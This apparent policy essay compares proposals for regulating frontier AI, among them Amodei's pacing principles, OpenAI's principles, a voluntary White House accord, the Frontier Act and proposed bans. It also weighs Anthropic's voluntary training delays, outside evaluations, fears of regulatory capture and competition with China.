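The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, shows how little a shared promise may require. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

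| Proposal or agreement | Who enforces it | What they could block | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A government agency | Training, internal use and release | The agency blocks the model; Amodei's outline sets no fine |
| OpenAI's principles | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| White House accord | Nobody with legal power | Nothing | Bad publicity |
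| Frontier Act, a bill from July 2026 | The commerce secretary | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Civil or criminal penalties |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which has sponsors from both parties. The Act gives the government stronger penalties than Amodei's outline does but lets it intervene less often, because the danger must be imminent. If a model could take over twelve water plants but nobody had yet planned an attack, officials might struggle to show that catastrophe was imminent. Under Amodei's pacing principle, they could block the model just for passing a threshold without the required safeguards.

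Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. He would make federal rules "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could set stricter rules in most areas.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker bill in Congress. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could have requested a block, and only federal judges in Washington could have granted one. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the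 draft left out some of what the company wanted because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into a bill. Mowshowitz rejected this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking Congress for what is in it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suggests drafting the strong bill that Amodei describes to test whether Anthropic would support it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, but Anthropic has not yet backed such a bill, and his principles currently have no more legal force than OpenAI's.

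### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic has also begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

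| Step | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month before it sold shares to the public | The original date, the new date, and whether the safety work is finished |
| 14-day wait | Almost nothing | Whether staff keep to it, and what they count as safety research |
| Release pause | Whether new models go on sale | Whether the classifiers have improved enough |
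| Embedded evaluators | Their published findings | The evidence that Anthropic redacts |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date. The best evidence for the delay is the S-1, which Anthropic filed in October before its stock market listing, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not describe the company's own timelines for development or release. Anthropic therefore publicised its restraint but told investors not to treat it as a commitment.

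The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he may lengthen it. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because Anthropic could log every research job that used the new model and let an evaluator publish whether the company had followed the rule.

METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings are better evidence for a speed limit than a chief executive's warning. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full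 employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Some redaction is reasonable, but a regulator would need to see the unredacted version.

### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself beyond human ability (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026).

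Alek Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give the strongest reason for going further than Amodei. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose, so approving models one at a time could give a "stamp of approval" to dangerous work. This objection applies to every preparedness framework. Safety buffers and a limit on perplexity would reduce the problem, but a regulator could still approve a model whose dangers no test had found.

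A ban is also hard to specify. In a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Existing models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others, so courts would have to decide which tasks counted.

Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because he expects it to bring great benefits, and because he thinks developers can make it safe. He promises to stop if he changes his mind about safety, but does not say what evidence would persuade him. OpenAI writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. It does not explain who would decide when to stop.

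### Who writes the rules, and who applies them

Other critics fear that large companies will use the rules to keep out competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a newly listed company worth about a trillion dollars can easily bear audits and waiting periods that would badly strain a challenger. Amodei replies that the rules would fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. These might be companies like those covered by Anthropic's framework of June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that framework covered developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and had either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

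Those conditions would exempt most start-ups, but not a well-funded challenger with one large model and little revenue. A regulator could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue. The standards OpenAI wants might favour incumbents more, because developers would agree on them among themselves, though OpenAI does ask that they accommodate different technical approaches.

HotAir raises the related concern that the few outside experts able to evaluate frontier models have close ties to the companies. This is a good reason for the government to employ some evaluators directly, which Amodei would allow. If private evaluators did the work, an agency could choose and pay them, using a levy on developers.

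A government that could block any training run might also abuse that power by favouring one company or punishing another for political reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei's answer is a defined administrative process, but his outline leaves open how quickly a company could appeal and who would hear the case. Under Anthropic's October draft, only a judge could block a model, which would have given companies more protection but made dangerous models harder to stop. A reasonable compromise would let the agency block a model immediately and require it to justify the decision to a court within a few weeks. OpenAI avoids the problem by giving no agency any power, so its proposal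 offers no way to stop a developer that refuses to cooperate.

### Rivals abroad

HotAir argues that pacing is impossible because an American law cannot bind Chinese laboratories. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that hasty regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China".

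Amodei would instead slow China by stopping exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting American companies' model weights and research secrets. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. He believes the United States is far enough ahead to allow some caution, though he says its lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

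This answer depends heavily on how well the controls work. If a 90-day wait delayed every new American model by the full 90 days and China did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two models. The actual delay would probably be shorter because developers could keep using older models during the wait. But if the Chinese laboratories are already as close as the Kimi result suggests, even a short delay could end the American lead.

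OpenAI asks every frontier laboratory to accept the same limits but offers no way to make foreign ones comply. Its proposed measure might help a little with verification, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If they include the base model, the version before post-training, anyone can measure its perplexity without their permission. But this is possible only after release, and it would not reveal a more capable model that a laboratory had kept private.
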